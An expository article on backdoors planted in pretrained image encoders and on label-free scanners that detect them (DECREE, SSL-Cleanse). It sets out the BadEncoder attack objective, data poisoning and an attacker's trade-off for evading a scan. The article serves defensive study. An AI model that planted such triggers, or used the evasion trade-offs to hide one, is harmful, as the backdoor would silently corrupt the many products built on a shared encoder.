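# Label-free trigger inversion for pretrained image and text encoders

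## What a backdoored encoder does and why label-based scanners fail on it

Label-free trigger inversion is a way of checking an encoder, a type of machine-learning model, for hidden behaviour that someone has planted in it. An encoder turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a vector called an embedding, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Other programs use the embedding in place of the raw input. A backdoored encoder gives normal embeddings until an input carries a secret trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture, and then it returns the embedding an attacker wants. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input change that would set off a backdoor, if there is one. The older form of the technique works through a model's list of classes one at a time. An encoder has no such list, and label-free methods work without one.

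### Encoders and what people build on them

Embeddings are useful because their directions track meaning. The vectors for two photographs of trucks should point in roughly the same direction, unlike those for a photograph of a truck and one of a cat. The usual measure of how closely two directions match is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors with opposite directions.

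Encoders can acquire this geometry without any human labels, and one common way is contrastive training. SimCLR, a well-known recipe, starts from a batch of N unlabelled images and makes two random variants of each by cropping, blurring or recolouring it. Two variants of one picture form a positive pair, and variants of different pictures form negative pairs. Training then adjusts the encoder to raise the cosine similarity of positive pairs and lower that of negative ones. For a positive pair (i, j) the loss is

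ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over every variant k except i itself. Here z is the vector for a variant (after a small extra network that sits on the encoder during training), and the "temperature" τ sets how heavily the closest wrong matches count. The loss is small when a variant's partner is much closer to it than anything else in the batch. OpenAI's CLIP applies the same idea to 400 million images and their captions from the internet. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a picture lands near its own caption.

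A developer can build a classifier by running a modest number of labelled images through a pretrained encoder f and training a small classifier g on the embeddings. The combined model is g(f(x)). With CLIP, the developer doesn't need labelled images. They can embed sentences such as "A photo of a truck" and "A photo of a ship", then give each new image the label whose sentence embedding is nearest. This is called zero-shot classification. Search similarly uses a sentence embedder to turn passages and queries into vectors, then returns the passages most similar to the query.

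Most people download a pretrained encoder because the data and computing power needed to train one cost too much. *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* (Friedman) reports 255.4 million downloads of one sentence embedder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, in a July 9, 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. That was more than any other model had, though downloads count file retrievals, not users. People also build new models from downloaded ones, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces 146 derivatives back to one IBM language model. Chatbots that accept pictures now use pretrained image encoders, and *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the people who build on such encoders often cannot say where they came from. A flaw in one popular encoder therefore reaches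 many products at once, which is why *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) calls such a flaw a "single point of failure".

### The attack

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) introduced the standard attack on image encoders. The attacker is either a dishonest provider or a third party who modifies a clean encoder and republishes it, for example on GitHub. The attacker does not tamper with the classifiers that other people later build on the encoder, and does not see their training data. The attacker has the clean encoder f, a set of unlabelled images, a trigger e, and at least one reference image r of the class that triggered inputs should be assigned to. If that class is "truck", a single picture of a truck from the internet is enough.

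Starting from f, the attacker fine-tunes a new encoder f′ to minimise a weighted sum of two losses. Write x ⊕ e for image x with the trigger stamped on it:

Effectiveness loss = −average over x of cos(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r)) − λ₁ · cos(f′(r), f(r))

Utility loss = −average over x of cos(f′(x), f(x))

The utility loss keeps clean inputs at their old embeddings, so tests on ordinary pictures don't reveal the backdoor. The effectiveness loss has two terms. The first pulls every triggered image, whatever it shows, towards the embedding of the truck, the target embedding. The λ₁ term keeps the truck's embedding where the clean encoder put it. Otherwise the triggered images might all cluster around a point that no classifier would label as a truck.

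Jia and colleagues tested whether each part of the objective matters. They trained an encoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and planted a backdoor triggered by a white square of 10 by 10 pixels. They then built a classifier on it for STL-10, another ten-class set of animals and vehicles. With the whole objective in place, the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that give the attacker's intended result, was 99.73%, with "truck" as the target label. With a clean encoder it was 10.38%, about what chance gives with ten classes. Accuracy on clean images was 76.18%, against 76.14% with the clean encoder, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. Dropping the λ₁ term cut the attack success rate to 59.15%. Dropping the utility loss cut accuracy to about 50% and the attack success rate to 9.09%.

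Given a photograph of a ship, the backdoored encoder places its embedding among those of other ships, and the classifier labels it "ship". If the square is added to the corner, the encoder places the embedding among those of trucks, and the same classifier labels it "truck". The classifier was trained on clean data, but it can't correct the error because its only input is the embedding.

The attack depends on the downstream classifier correctly labelling the reference image, which the attacker doesn't control. Two other truck pictures gave attack success rates of 11.64% and 0.23% because the classifier mislabelled them. Using all three pictures together restored the rate to 99.24%. An attacker can also target several classifiers through one encoder. Jia and colleagues planted three triggers in a single encoder, each aimed at a class in a different dataset, and all three worked at least 93%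 of the time. The method also worked on CLIP's image encoder, where the attack succeeded 99.96% of the time against zero-shot classifiers for STL-10 and reduced clean accuracy by 1.8 points.

An attacker can also poison an encoder by slipping doctored images into the web data from which somebody else trains it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) explains that older attacks on ordinary classifiers tie the trigger directly to a label, whereas these attacks entangle the trigger with the target class's embeddings and produce the wrong label only as a consequence.

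### Neural Cleanse and its list of classes

An earlier scanner for backdoored classifiers, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), is based on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. It takes a large change to the images to make a clean classifier label all of them as, say, "stop sign". If someone has planted a trigger for that class, a change no bigger than the trigger is enough.

Their scanner picks a class and assumes it is the attacker's target. It then looks for a patch that makes the model assign all images to that class. The patch consists of a pattern Δ of pixel colours and a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, where 1 replaces the pixel with the pattern and 0 leaves it unchanged. The search minimises the classification error towards the chosen class plus λ times the sum of the mask values, so it favours small patches that work. The scanner adjusts λ during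 the search to keep more than 99% of the images classified as the chosen class. It repeats the search for every class to find each one's smallest patch.

The last step is an outlier test. Suppose ten classes need patches of size 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 115. The median is 97.5, and the median distance from it is 10, which becomes 14.8 when multiplied by a standard correction factor of 1.4826. The patch of size 20 lies 77.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 77.5 / 14.8, or about 5.2. The patch of size 80 scores only 1.2. Wang and colleagues flag any class with an unusually small patch and an index above 2. In their tests, all six backdoored classifiers scored above 3 and the clean versions stayed below 2. Scanning time grows with the number of classes, and scanning a face recogniser with 1,283 people took 5.2 hours.

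This procedure fails at its first step on an encoder. The encoder's output is a point in a continuous space, and the attacker's target could be any point in that space, so there is no class to assume as the target and no error towards that class to minimise. The outlier test also fails because it compares each class's patch with the patches of the other classes.

An obvious workaround is to build a classifier on top of the suspect encoder and scan that. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. They backdoored a CIFAR-10 encoder, using a picture of the digit one from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as the target. They then trained three classifiers on this encoder, for SVHN, STL-10 and the German traffic signs of GTSRB, and ran Neural Cleanse on each. They also ran ABS, a scanner that stimulates individual neurons to find suspicious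 ones and flags a score above 0.88. Jia and colleagues had run Neural Cleanse on the same three kinds of classifier, but they used a separate encoder for each, with one of that classifier's own classes as the target.

| Classifier scanned | Neural Cleanse, SVHN target (Feng and colleagues) | ABS, SVHN target (Feng and colleagues) | Neural Cleanse, target among the classifier's own classes (Jia and colleagues) |
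|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.18 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| STL-10 | 1.23 | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| GTSRB | 1.49 | 0.36 | 1.94 |

In the trial by Feng and colleagues, both scanners flag the SVHN classifier and neither flags the other two, although all three use the same encoder. A defender would therefore have to guess which task the attacker had in mind and obtain training data for it, which may be private. In the last column, every classifier includes the attacker's class, yet every Neural Cleanse score is below 2. The two SVHN results, 2.18 and 1.34, come from nearly the same set-up with the same target digit. In these trials, including the attacker's class seems necessary for detection but is clearly not sufficient.

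The low STL-10 score in the Feng trial is surprising. Triggered images still land on the embedding of a house number, and the STL-10 classifier must assign that embedding some label. A small patch that sends nearly every image to one class should therefore exist, and the scanner should find it. The embedding may lie so close to a border between classes that the label varies from image to image, but the trial doesn't establish this. A backdoor can still do harm when the user's classifier lacks the attacker's class. When Li and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on a poisoned encoder trained on CIFAR-100, accuracy dropped from 55.7% on clean images to 20.5% on triggered ones.

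Zero-shot classification is even harder to scan. Once a user has fixed a list of captions, those captions act as classes and a scanner could loop over them, so Feng and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they write that there is no classifier to scan at all. But the defender would again have to guess the list, and there is no limit to the captions that users of a shared encoder might choose.

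MNTD is another option, and it needs no class list. It trains a small classifier, the judge, on many models known to be clean or backdoored, then uses it to classify a new model. Jia and colleagues built 200 clean and 200 backdoored encoders to train such judges, which averaged 52% accuracy on six test encoders, barely better than random guessing. They say more training encoders might help, but making them is slow. Feng and colleagues cite 48 hours to make one backdoored encoder by contrastive training. At that rate, the 2,048 that MNTD's design calls for would take about eleven years of machine time. Fine-tuning clean encoders, as BadEncoder does, would be quicker, but the judge might then detect only that style of attack.

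### Counting a scanner's hits and misses

DECREE, a scanner by Feng and colleagues, works without a classifier. It searches for a small patch that makes the embeddings of unrelated images very similar. In their tests, it flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and 2 of 111 clean ones.

Recall is the share of backdoored models that the scanner flags, here 330 of 333, or 99.1%. Precision is the share of flagged models that are backdoored, here 330 of 332, or 99.4%, and it would be lower in a pool with a smaller share of backdoored models. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that the scanner flags, here 2 of 111, or 1.8%. All three depend on the threshold the tester sets for flagging a model, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen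 clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. DECREE's AUROC was 0.998.

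## DECREE: searching for a small patch that makes image embeddings collapse together

DECREE, which Feng and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, searches for a small patch that maps all images to the same point in the embedding space. The search doesn't fix that point in advance, so unlike Neural Cleanse, it doesn't need a target class.

### Triggered images crowd together

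DECREE starts from a measurement on two encoders trained on CIFAR-10, one clean and one backdoored. For each encoder, Feng and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images, first without the trigger and then with it stamped on every image.

| Encoder | Average similarity without the trigger | Average similarity with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
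| Clean | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
| Backdoored | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

In the clean encoder, the trigger makes the image embeddings slightly more alike, presumably because the images now share a patch. Their average cosine similarity is still only 0.29, an angle of about 73 degrees. In the backdoored encoder, the same patch raises the average to 0.9904, or about 8 degrees, so ships, frogs and trucks have almost the same embedding. Without the trigger, the two encoders have similar averages, 0.22 and 0.24, so a defender who embeds only ordinary images has little evidence of the backdoor.

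Triggered embeddings crowd together because BadEncoder's effectiveness loss pulls them all towards the target embedding. If each has a cosine similarity of c with the target, any two have a similarity of at least 2c² − 1, because the angle between them is at most twice the angle to the target. For c = 0.995, that minimum is 0.98. A defender can therefore check whether triggered embeddings are similar to each other without knowing the target.

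Feng and colleagues call the region where triggered embeddings land a "dense area". In their plots, it sits among the clusters of clean images, close enough that a small change to an image moves its embedding there. A clean encoder has no such area, and bringing the embeddings of unrelated images together takes a much larger change. This is the shortcut idea behind Neural Cleanse, with the dense area in place of the target class.

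### The search

The search uses gradients, so the defender needs the encoder's weights. The defender also needs a shadow dataset of clean images, which need no labels. Feng and colleagues used 1,000 images.

As in Neural Cleanse, the patch consists of a pattern t and a mask m, and both start out random. To stamp the patch on an image x, the scanner blends image and pattern at each pixel (i, j) and colour channel c:

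x′(i, j, c) = m(i, j) · x(i, j, c) + (1 − m(i, j)) · t(i, j, c)

The original pixel stays where m is 1, and the pattern replaces it where m is 0. Values in between mix the two. With m = 0.25, an image pixel of brightness 0.8 and a pattern pixel of brightness 0.2 give 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. The patches that attackers plant usually replace pixels completely, but Wang and colleagues point out that a continuous mask makes the operation differentiable. An optimiser can then improve the mask in small steps.

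The scanner next draws a batch of N images from the shadow dataset, stamps the same patch on all of them and runs them through the encoder E. In the CIFAR-10 tests N was 128. The loss is the average similarity over all pairs in the batch, with a minus sign so that lower is better:

L(m, t) = −(1/N²) Σₚ Σ_q cos(E(x′ₚ), E(x′_q))

This average has a simple geometric meaning. Scale every embedding to length 1 and call the results u₁ to u_N. Then

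(1/N²) Σₚ Σ_q uₚ · u_q = ‖(1/N) Σₚ uₚ‖²

so the average similarity is the squared length of the mean vector. Vectors that point in many directions cancel out, and their mean is short. Vectors that all point the same way have a mean of length 1. An average similarity of 0.99 gives a mean of length 0.995, and the embeddings then lie on average less than six degrees from the mean direction. The sum also pairs each image with itself, which always contributes 1, but in a batch of 128 these pairs are under 1% of the total.

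The loss alone would not tell a backdoored encoder from a clean one, because any encoder has a patch that minimises it perfectly. Cover the whole picture, and all stamped images become identical, as do their embeddings. What differs between encoders is how small the patch can be. The scanner therefore solves a constrained problem:

minimise Σ (1 − m(i, j)) subject to L(m, t) < −0.99

DECREE looks for the smallest replaced area that brings the average similarity above 0.99. This threshold is high enough that the real trigger in the measurement above, which reached 0.9904, would only just have passed it.

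The DECREE paper (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives its objective as minimising ‖m‖₁, the sum of the mask values, although a mask value of 1 in its blending formula means "keep the pixel". Taken literally, the best mask would be zero everywhere, so every encoder would score zero and be judged backdoored. The reported scores make sense only as replaced areas, so the method must minimise the sum of 1 − m instead. The slip probably comes from Neural Cleanse, where a mask value of 1 means "replace the pixel". DECREE's code repository lists the Neural Cleanse code among its inspirations.

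Gradient-based optimisers don't handle a hard constraint like this one directly. A search for a collapsing patch can instead use an adjustable size penalty, as Neural Cleanse does, raising it while the similarity is above 0.99 and lowering it when the similarity falls below. The search may miss the smallest patch that works, so the size it returns is only an upper limit on that patch's size. A poor search therefore makes a backdoored encoder look cleaner than it is.

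### From patch size to verdict

Encoders take images of different sizes, so DECREE turns the size of the patch into a proportion. It divides the L1 norm of the patch, which is the sum of the replaced amounts, by the largest L1 norm that any input to the encoder could have. Feng and colleagues call the result the proportionate L1 norm, or PL1:

PL1 = L1 norm of the patch / (3 × height × width)

The 3 is the number of colour channels, and the paper's norms count each replaced pixel once per channel. DECREE flags an encoder when PL1 is below 0.1, meaning a patch equivalent to less than a tenth of the image is enough to collapse the embeddings.

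For example, DECREE was tested on five CIFAR-10 encoders backdoored with a white square of 10 by 10 pixels in the lower right corner. The patches it found had an average L1 norm of 113.99. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the largest possible norm is 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072, so the score is 113.99 / 3,072 = 0.037. This is well below 0.1, so DECREE flags the encoders. The average norm is equivalent to 113.99 / 3, or about 38 fully replaced pixels. The planted square has 100 pixels, or 9.8% of the image, so the search reached the dense area with a patch well under half the size of the real trigger.

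Feng and colleagues argue that the difference arises because an encoder learns only part of its trigger. They also varied the size of the planted square. A 5-by-5-pixel square, which covers 2.4% of the image, gave a score of 0.012, and a 14-by-14-pixel square, which covers 19.1%, gave 0.049. They use these results to justify the threshold, arguing that a trigger covering more than a fifth of the image would be hard to hide and that the smaller triggers they tested scored far below 0.1.

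The colour of the square made a bigger difference. Green and purple squares averaged 0.082 and 0.081, more than twice the score for white. Both averages, taken over five encoders, are still below the threshold, but individual encoders may have come closer to it. Moving the white square to the centre or the upper left corner changed little (0.044 and 0.040). Textured patches were the easiest to find, with scores of 0.016 and 0.019.

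The score adds up how much of each pixel is replaced, so 38 fully replaced pixels count the same as 380 pixels that are each one-tenth replaced. In the examples that Feng and colleagues show, the patches recovered from backdoored encoders gather towards the corner where the real trigger sits, while those from clean encoders spread across the whole image. Someone inspecting the patch could use this difference as a second sign of a backdoor, but DECREE's verdict depends only on the score.

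### The 2023 trial on 444 encoders

In the main trial, DECREE detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. The trial covered three kinds of attack on image encoders. The first used an image as the target and attacked encoders trained only on images. The second also used an image as the target but attacked CLIP encoders. Feng and colleagues used the BadEncoder code for both. The third attacked CLIP encoders with a piece of text as the target. It comes from Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis, who add triggered images to the training data, paired with captions about the attacker's chosen class. They had not released their code, so Feng and colleagues rebuilt the attack from its published description.

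The table breaks down the results by set-up. The last two columns give the scores of the one clean and one backdoored encoder pictured in the paper for each set-up. ResNet-18, 34 and 50 are versions of a standard image network with 18, 34 and 50 layers.

| Training data and network | Attack target | Clean encoders flagged | Backdoored encoders caught | PL1, clean example | PL1, backdoored example |
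|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Image | 2 of 30 | 90 of 90 | 0.154 | 0.047 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | Image | 0 of 30 | 90 of 90 | 0.118 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Image | 0 of 15 | 45 of 45 | 0.191 | 0.043 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Image | 0 of 12 | 36 of 36 | 0.111 | 0.053 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Image | 0 of 12 | 36 of 36 | 0.167 | 0.054 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Text | 0 of 12 | 33 of 36 | 0.167 | 0.054 |

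Both false alarms come from the smallest network, where 2 of 30 clean encoders, or 6.7%, scored below 0.1.

All three encoders that DECREE missed are CLIP encoders with a text target built on the word "one", for the digit in SVHN. DECREE caught 9 of these 12 and cleared all 12 clean encoders, so it was right on 21 of 24, or 87.5%, the lowest accuracy in the trial. Feng and colleagues explain that a text attack has many targets. The attacker puts the chosen word into 18 templates, such as "a photo of a …" and "a blurry photo of the …", and each sentence has its own embedding. The embeddings of triggered images then spread over a wider area than when the target is a single picture. It makes sense that a search that requires a similarity of 0.99 needs a larger patch in that case. But the attacks with the words "priority" and "truck" used the same templates, and DECREE caught all 24 of those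 encoders, so the spread of targets can't be the whole explanation.

The DECREE paper adds that a slightly higher threshold would have separated the text-target encoders from the clean ones. AUROC, computed separately for each group, was 0.999 for the CIFAR-10 encoders and 1.000 for the ImageNet and CLIP encoders, so every backdoored CLIP encoder, including the three misses, scored below every clean CLIP encoder. The search worked on those three, but their scores were above the fixed threshold of 0.1. Raising the threshold for every encoder would probably add false alarms among the ResNet-18 models, so a defender would have to set it separately for each family of encoders.

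The results on larger images also show that the score only loosely tracks the size of the real trigger. ImageNet and CLIP encoders take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the attacker's 24-by-24 square covers 1.1% of the image. The patches recovered from the backdoored examples cover more than 5%, over four times the area of the real trigger. On CIFAR-10, the recovered patches were smaller than the real ones. Perhaps the search stops short of the best patch on large images, or perhaps the real trigger doesn't bring these encoders all the way to a similarity of 0.99. Feng and colleagues say that detection doesn't require recovering the exact trigger, and the results support this. Still, oversized patches raise the scores of backdoored encoders, which narrows the gap between them and clean ones. The backdoored ImageNet example scored 0.053, and the clean one scored 0.111, barely above the threshold.

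The choice of encoders makes the trial easier than a real search for backdoors would be. For image targets, DECREE includes only backdoored encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. For text targets, it requires a minimum score on Carlini and Terzis's measure of backdoor strength. The 99.1% recall therefore applies to backdoors that almost always work. The clean encoders may also be less varied than their number suggests. The CLIP set-ups started from a pretrained OpenAI encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet with SimCLR, so the clean CLIP encoders are probably similar to one another. The clean examples for the two CLIP rows have the same L1 norm to the first decimal. If the same twelve encoders serve in both rows, the trial had 99 different clean encoders, not 111.

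DECREE is also fast because it recovers one patch per encoder rather than one per class. Scanning a CIFAR-10 encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. Neural Cleanse took about 5 minutes with ResNet-18 and 10 minutes with ResNet-34, while ABS took about 3 and 6 minutes, respectively. Those two scanners also needed a downstream classifier, which took more than an hour to train. The DECREE paper gives no comparable timings for the larger ImageNet and CLIP encoders.

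### Scanning without the training images

In most of the CIFAR-10 tests, the shadow dataset was a small sample of the encoder's training images. Feng and colleagues assume that a defender might have up to 10% of them, but the scan works with far fewer. The average score for the white-square encoders was 0.037 with 1,000 images, 0.035 with 100 and 0.034 with 50.

A defender who downloads an encoder often has none of its training images, so one experiment used STL-10 images to scan encoders trained on CIFAR-10. The attack targets came from GTSRB and SVHN. The scores of clean and backdoored encoders again fell into separate groups. The proposed explanation is that the attack depends on a strong link between the trigger and the target embedding, so it shouldn't matter which images carry the patch during the search.

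The reasoning is sound for a trigger that works on any image, but the test is easy. STL-10 shows nearly the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10, and an encoder that has seen only those will spread their embeddings well apart. A shadow dataset of X-rays would be a harder test, because an encoder that has never seen an X-ray may already give them all similar embeddings. A small patch could then push the similarity above 0.99 even on a clean encoder. Feng and colleagues did not test a shadow dataset this different from the training data.

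Feng and colleagues also count the CLIP results as evidence, because OpenAI never published CLIP's training data. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they had fine-tuned those encoders on ImageNet, and the data folder in their repository holds only CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The CLIP scans therefore probably used images from a dataset used in fine-tuning.

### A later run on CLIP transformers

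All the encoders in the 2023 trial are ResNets. Many newer image encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into tiles and process them as a sequence. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) is mainly about removing backdoors but includes an independent run of DECREE on two CLIP vision transformers, the smaller ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14.

The researchers fine-tuned both models on 500,000 pairs of images and captions. In 1,500 of the pairs they stamped a patch of random noise, 16 by 16 pixels, at a random position in the image and used a caption with the word "banana". Afterwards the patch made the smaller model label ImageNet pictures as bananas 84.48% of the time, and the larger one 99.93% of the time. DECREE returned these scores:

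| Model | PL1, clean | PL1, backdoored with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 0.147 | 0.021 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.301 | 0.019 |

The clean score is 7 times the backdoored one for the smaller model and 15 times for the larger, which are wider gaps than in any of the 2023 examples. The attack on the smaller model would have failed the 2023 trial's 99% requirement, so DECREE can catch at least some backdoors that are not fully reliable. But one clean and one backdoored encoder of each size are too few to estimate an error rate. The same run included triggers that alter the whole picture, a kind on which DECREE has had mixed results.

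The 2025 researchers compared each suspect with a clean encoder of the same architecture instead of using a fixed cut-off. This is sensible because one of their two clean CLIP models scored twice as high as the other. Together with the 2023 examples, clean scores range from 0.111 to 0.301. A score of 0.12 would be normal for the ImageNet ResNet-50 but very suspicious for a ViT-L/14. The comparison requires a clean reference model that the defender trusts, and there may not be one for an encoder from an unknown source.

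The researchers also tested how well a recovered patch can stand in for the real trigger. They stamped DECREE's patch on clean images and inferred the attacker's target from the ImageNet class the backdoored model assigned. They then paired the stamped images with captions for that class and fine-tuned a copy of the model on the pairs, which strengthened the backdoor. The difference between the copy's weights and the original's gives a direction in which the backdoor grows, so they moved the original weights the opposite way until the backdoor faded.

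On ViT-B/32, this cut the attack success rate from 84.48% to 0.33%, about as well as the same procedure with the real trigger (0.38%). On ViT-L/14, it cut the rate from 99.93% to 15.28%, compared with 0.14% using the real trigger. The patch recovered for the larger model was therefore good enough for detection but an imperfect substitute for the attacker's patch. Clean accuracy hardly changed for either model. The recovered patches were again too large, at about four times the area of the real one, which covers 0.5% of the image.

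### An attacker who expects the scan

A scanner that detects ordinary attacks may still miss one from an attacker who knows about it. Feng and colleagues therefore tested DECREE on a modified attack that gives up some strength for a better chance of passing the scan. They trained ten ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 for each setting and averaged the results.

| Emphasis on evasion | PL1 | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
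|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.056 | 99.73% | 76.22% |
| Low | 0.084 | 93.60% | 72.95% |
| Medium | 0.140 | 69.90% | 72.48% |
| High | 0.276 | 31.00% | 72.08% |

At the medium setting, the encoders score 0.140 on average, which passes as clean, but the attack now fails on three images out of ten. The authors conclude that it is difficult to evade DECREE while keeping a high attack success rate. This trade-off arises because images whose embeddings cluster less tightly around the target are also more likely to miss its class.

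How reassuring this is depends on what the attacker needs. An attack that works on seven images in ten is still dangerous if the attacker can try again with another image. A user who downloads the encoder might not notice the loss of about four points of clean accuracy, because they have no clean version for comparison. The test also covers only one way of evading the scan, chosen by the scanner's own designers, on one small type of encoder. Other attackers may find ways to evade it that sacrifice less accuracy or attack success.

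### Why the method stops at images

DECREE searches for a trigger by changing pixel values in tiny steps, using the gradient to choose each change. Text can't be changed this way, because there is no word one hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". DECREE could still handle the text-target attacks in the trial, since their triggers were patches on images and only the target was a sentence. Feng and colleagues name attacks on text encoders as the limitation of their work, because text is made of discrete units, which makes a trigger made of words harder to recover. DECREE does not currently handle such triggers.

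## SSL-Cleanse: replacing the missing labels with clusters

Unlike DECREE, which needs no list of classes, *SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues), also from March 2023, keeps Neural Cleanse's loop over classes. It creates the classes by grouping unlabelled images by their embeddings. For each group, it then searches for the smallest patch that moves other images into that group. If one group needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the method flags the encoder.

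### From embeddings to stand-in classes

Pictures of similar things have similar embeddings, so the embeddings form clusters that an algorithm can find. The standard algorithm, k-means, starts with K centres and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its assigned embeddings and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

K-means needs K in advance, but a defender who has downloaded an encoder doesn't know how many clumps there are. Adding clusters always tightens the fit, even up to one cluster per image, where the clustering is useless. The gain is usually large until K reaches the number of real clumps and small after that, so a plot of fit against K bends near that number. Zheng and colleagues estimate K with Sliding Window Kneedle. Kneedle is an existing algorithm for finding such bends, and the sliding window averages neighbouring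 points so that noise isn't mistaken for the bend.

The next step, which they call representation-oriented trigger reverse, is Neural Cleanse's search with the distance to a cluster in place of the classification error. With Neural Cleanse's pattern Δ and mask m, and x′ for the stamped image, the loss for cluster k has the form

L(m, Δ) = average over x of D(f(x′), cₖ) + λ · Σ m(i, j)

where f is the encoder, cₖ is an embedding that represents cluster k, and D measures the distance between two embeddings. The second term is Neural Cleanse's size penalty. The scanner runs this search once per cluster and ends up with K patches.

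The verdict comes from Neural Cleanse's outlier test, with the same threshold of 2 for the anomaly index.

The choice of K affects this test. If K is too high, k-means may split the target class, say trucks, across two clusters, and a small patch is then enough to reach either one. In the earlier example of ten patches, where one patch of size 20 stood out with an index of 5.2, changing a second patch to 20 leaves the index at 5.2, because two outliers barely change the median. If five of the ten patches had size 20, the index would drop to 0.7 and the encoder would pass. So a few surplus clusters do little harm, but splitting the target class across many clusters can hide the backdoor. If K is too low, trucks may share a cluster with cars and ships. The centre then lies between them, and a trigger that sends every image to the trucks does not quite reach it.

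A large K also makes a clean encoder more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a clean encoder's patch sizes followed a bell curve, each cluster would have a 2.3% chance of a patch small enough to give an index above 2. The chance of at least one such patch would be about 21% with 10 clusters and 90% with 100. Real patch sizes seem to produce fewer outliers than that, since Neural Cleanse did not flag its clean face recogniser with 1,283 classes. But those classes came from real labels. Clusters divide the data more crudely, so their patch sizes may well vary more.

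### The test on 1,200 encoders

Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 1,200 encoders and report an average detection success rate of 82.2% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Retraining flagged encoders to ignore the recovered patch cut the attack success rate to 0.3% on average.

The average of 82.2% doesn't separate missed backdoors from false alarms. If it weights all encoders equally and half of them are backdoored, the scanner could be catching 64.4% of the backdoored encoders without flagging any clean ones, or catching all of them while flagging 35.6% of the clean ones. A defender would treat a warning differently in those two cases.

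SSL-Cleanse's 82.2% is not directly comparable with the 99.1% of backdoored encoders that DECREE caught, because the two trials covered different attacks. *GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reports that SSL-Cleanse defends against two attacks, SSL-Backdoor and ESTAS, both of which poison the training data with a patch. It puts the usual success rate of SSL-Backdoor at around 33%. A backdoor that works on one image in three leaves a much fainter trace than the image-target attacks in DECREE's trial, which almost always succeed, so SSL-Cleanse probably had the harder task.

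Clusters suit the poisoning attacks in one respect. In SSL-Backdoor, the attacker adds the patch to training images of the target class, and the encoder learns to associate the patch with that class. The training data includes many images of the target class, so they probably form their own cluster.

### One search or many

SSL-Cleanse and DECREE both assume that a single small patch works on nearly every image. DECREE looks for a patch that brings the embeddings of stamped images close together at any location, while SSL-Cleanse requires them to land at a location the defender chose beforehand.

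Searching for a trigger in each cluster takes longer as the number of clusters grows. At DECREE's speed of 15 to 20 seconds per search on a CIFAR-10 encoder, 10 clusters would take about three minutes, 100 about half an hour, and 1,000 between four and six hours. Larger images would take longer. The search time matters most for general-purpose encoders such as CLIP's, whose training data covers far more than ten kinds of things.

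The more serious problem is that the clusters may not include the attacker's target. BadEncoder's attacker can choose any picture as the target, including one from a category that the defender's images don't contain. In the main DECREE trial, for instance, the target for some of the CIFAR-10 encoders was a house number. Clustering CIFAR-10 images would produce clusters for airplanes, frogs and so on, but not for digits.

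How well the scan works then depends on how close the target lies to a cluster. Suppose the nearest centre has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the target embedding, an angle of about 53 degrees. The real trigger brings all the stamped images together, so a collapse search can find it. But it leaves them 53 degrees from the nearest centre, so SSL-Cleanse treats the patch as a failure. The search has to enlarge or change the patch to cover the remaining distance, and the backdoor doesn't help with that. The nearest cluster may still need a somewhat smaller patch than the others, but perhaps not small enough to count as an outlier. The defender can lower this risk by clustering a more varied set of images, but that means more clusters, more searches and more chances of a false alarm, and the attacker can still pick an unusual target.

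The extra searches let SSL-Cleanse compare each patch with the other patches from the same encoder. DECREE instead uses a fixed cut-off, which does not account for how much clean encoders differ. If an encoder is easy to disturb, the patches for all its clusters will be small, so the outlier test does not flag one just for being small. This is an advantage for a defender who has no clean reference model.

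Cluster-wise search can also handle looser attacks than DECREE, which requires the embeddings of stamped images to have an average similarity above 0.99. The embeddings don't need to be nearly identical when the search targets a cluster, because a cluster's members also differ from one another. How much the embeddings can differ depends on how the search balances distance against patch size.

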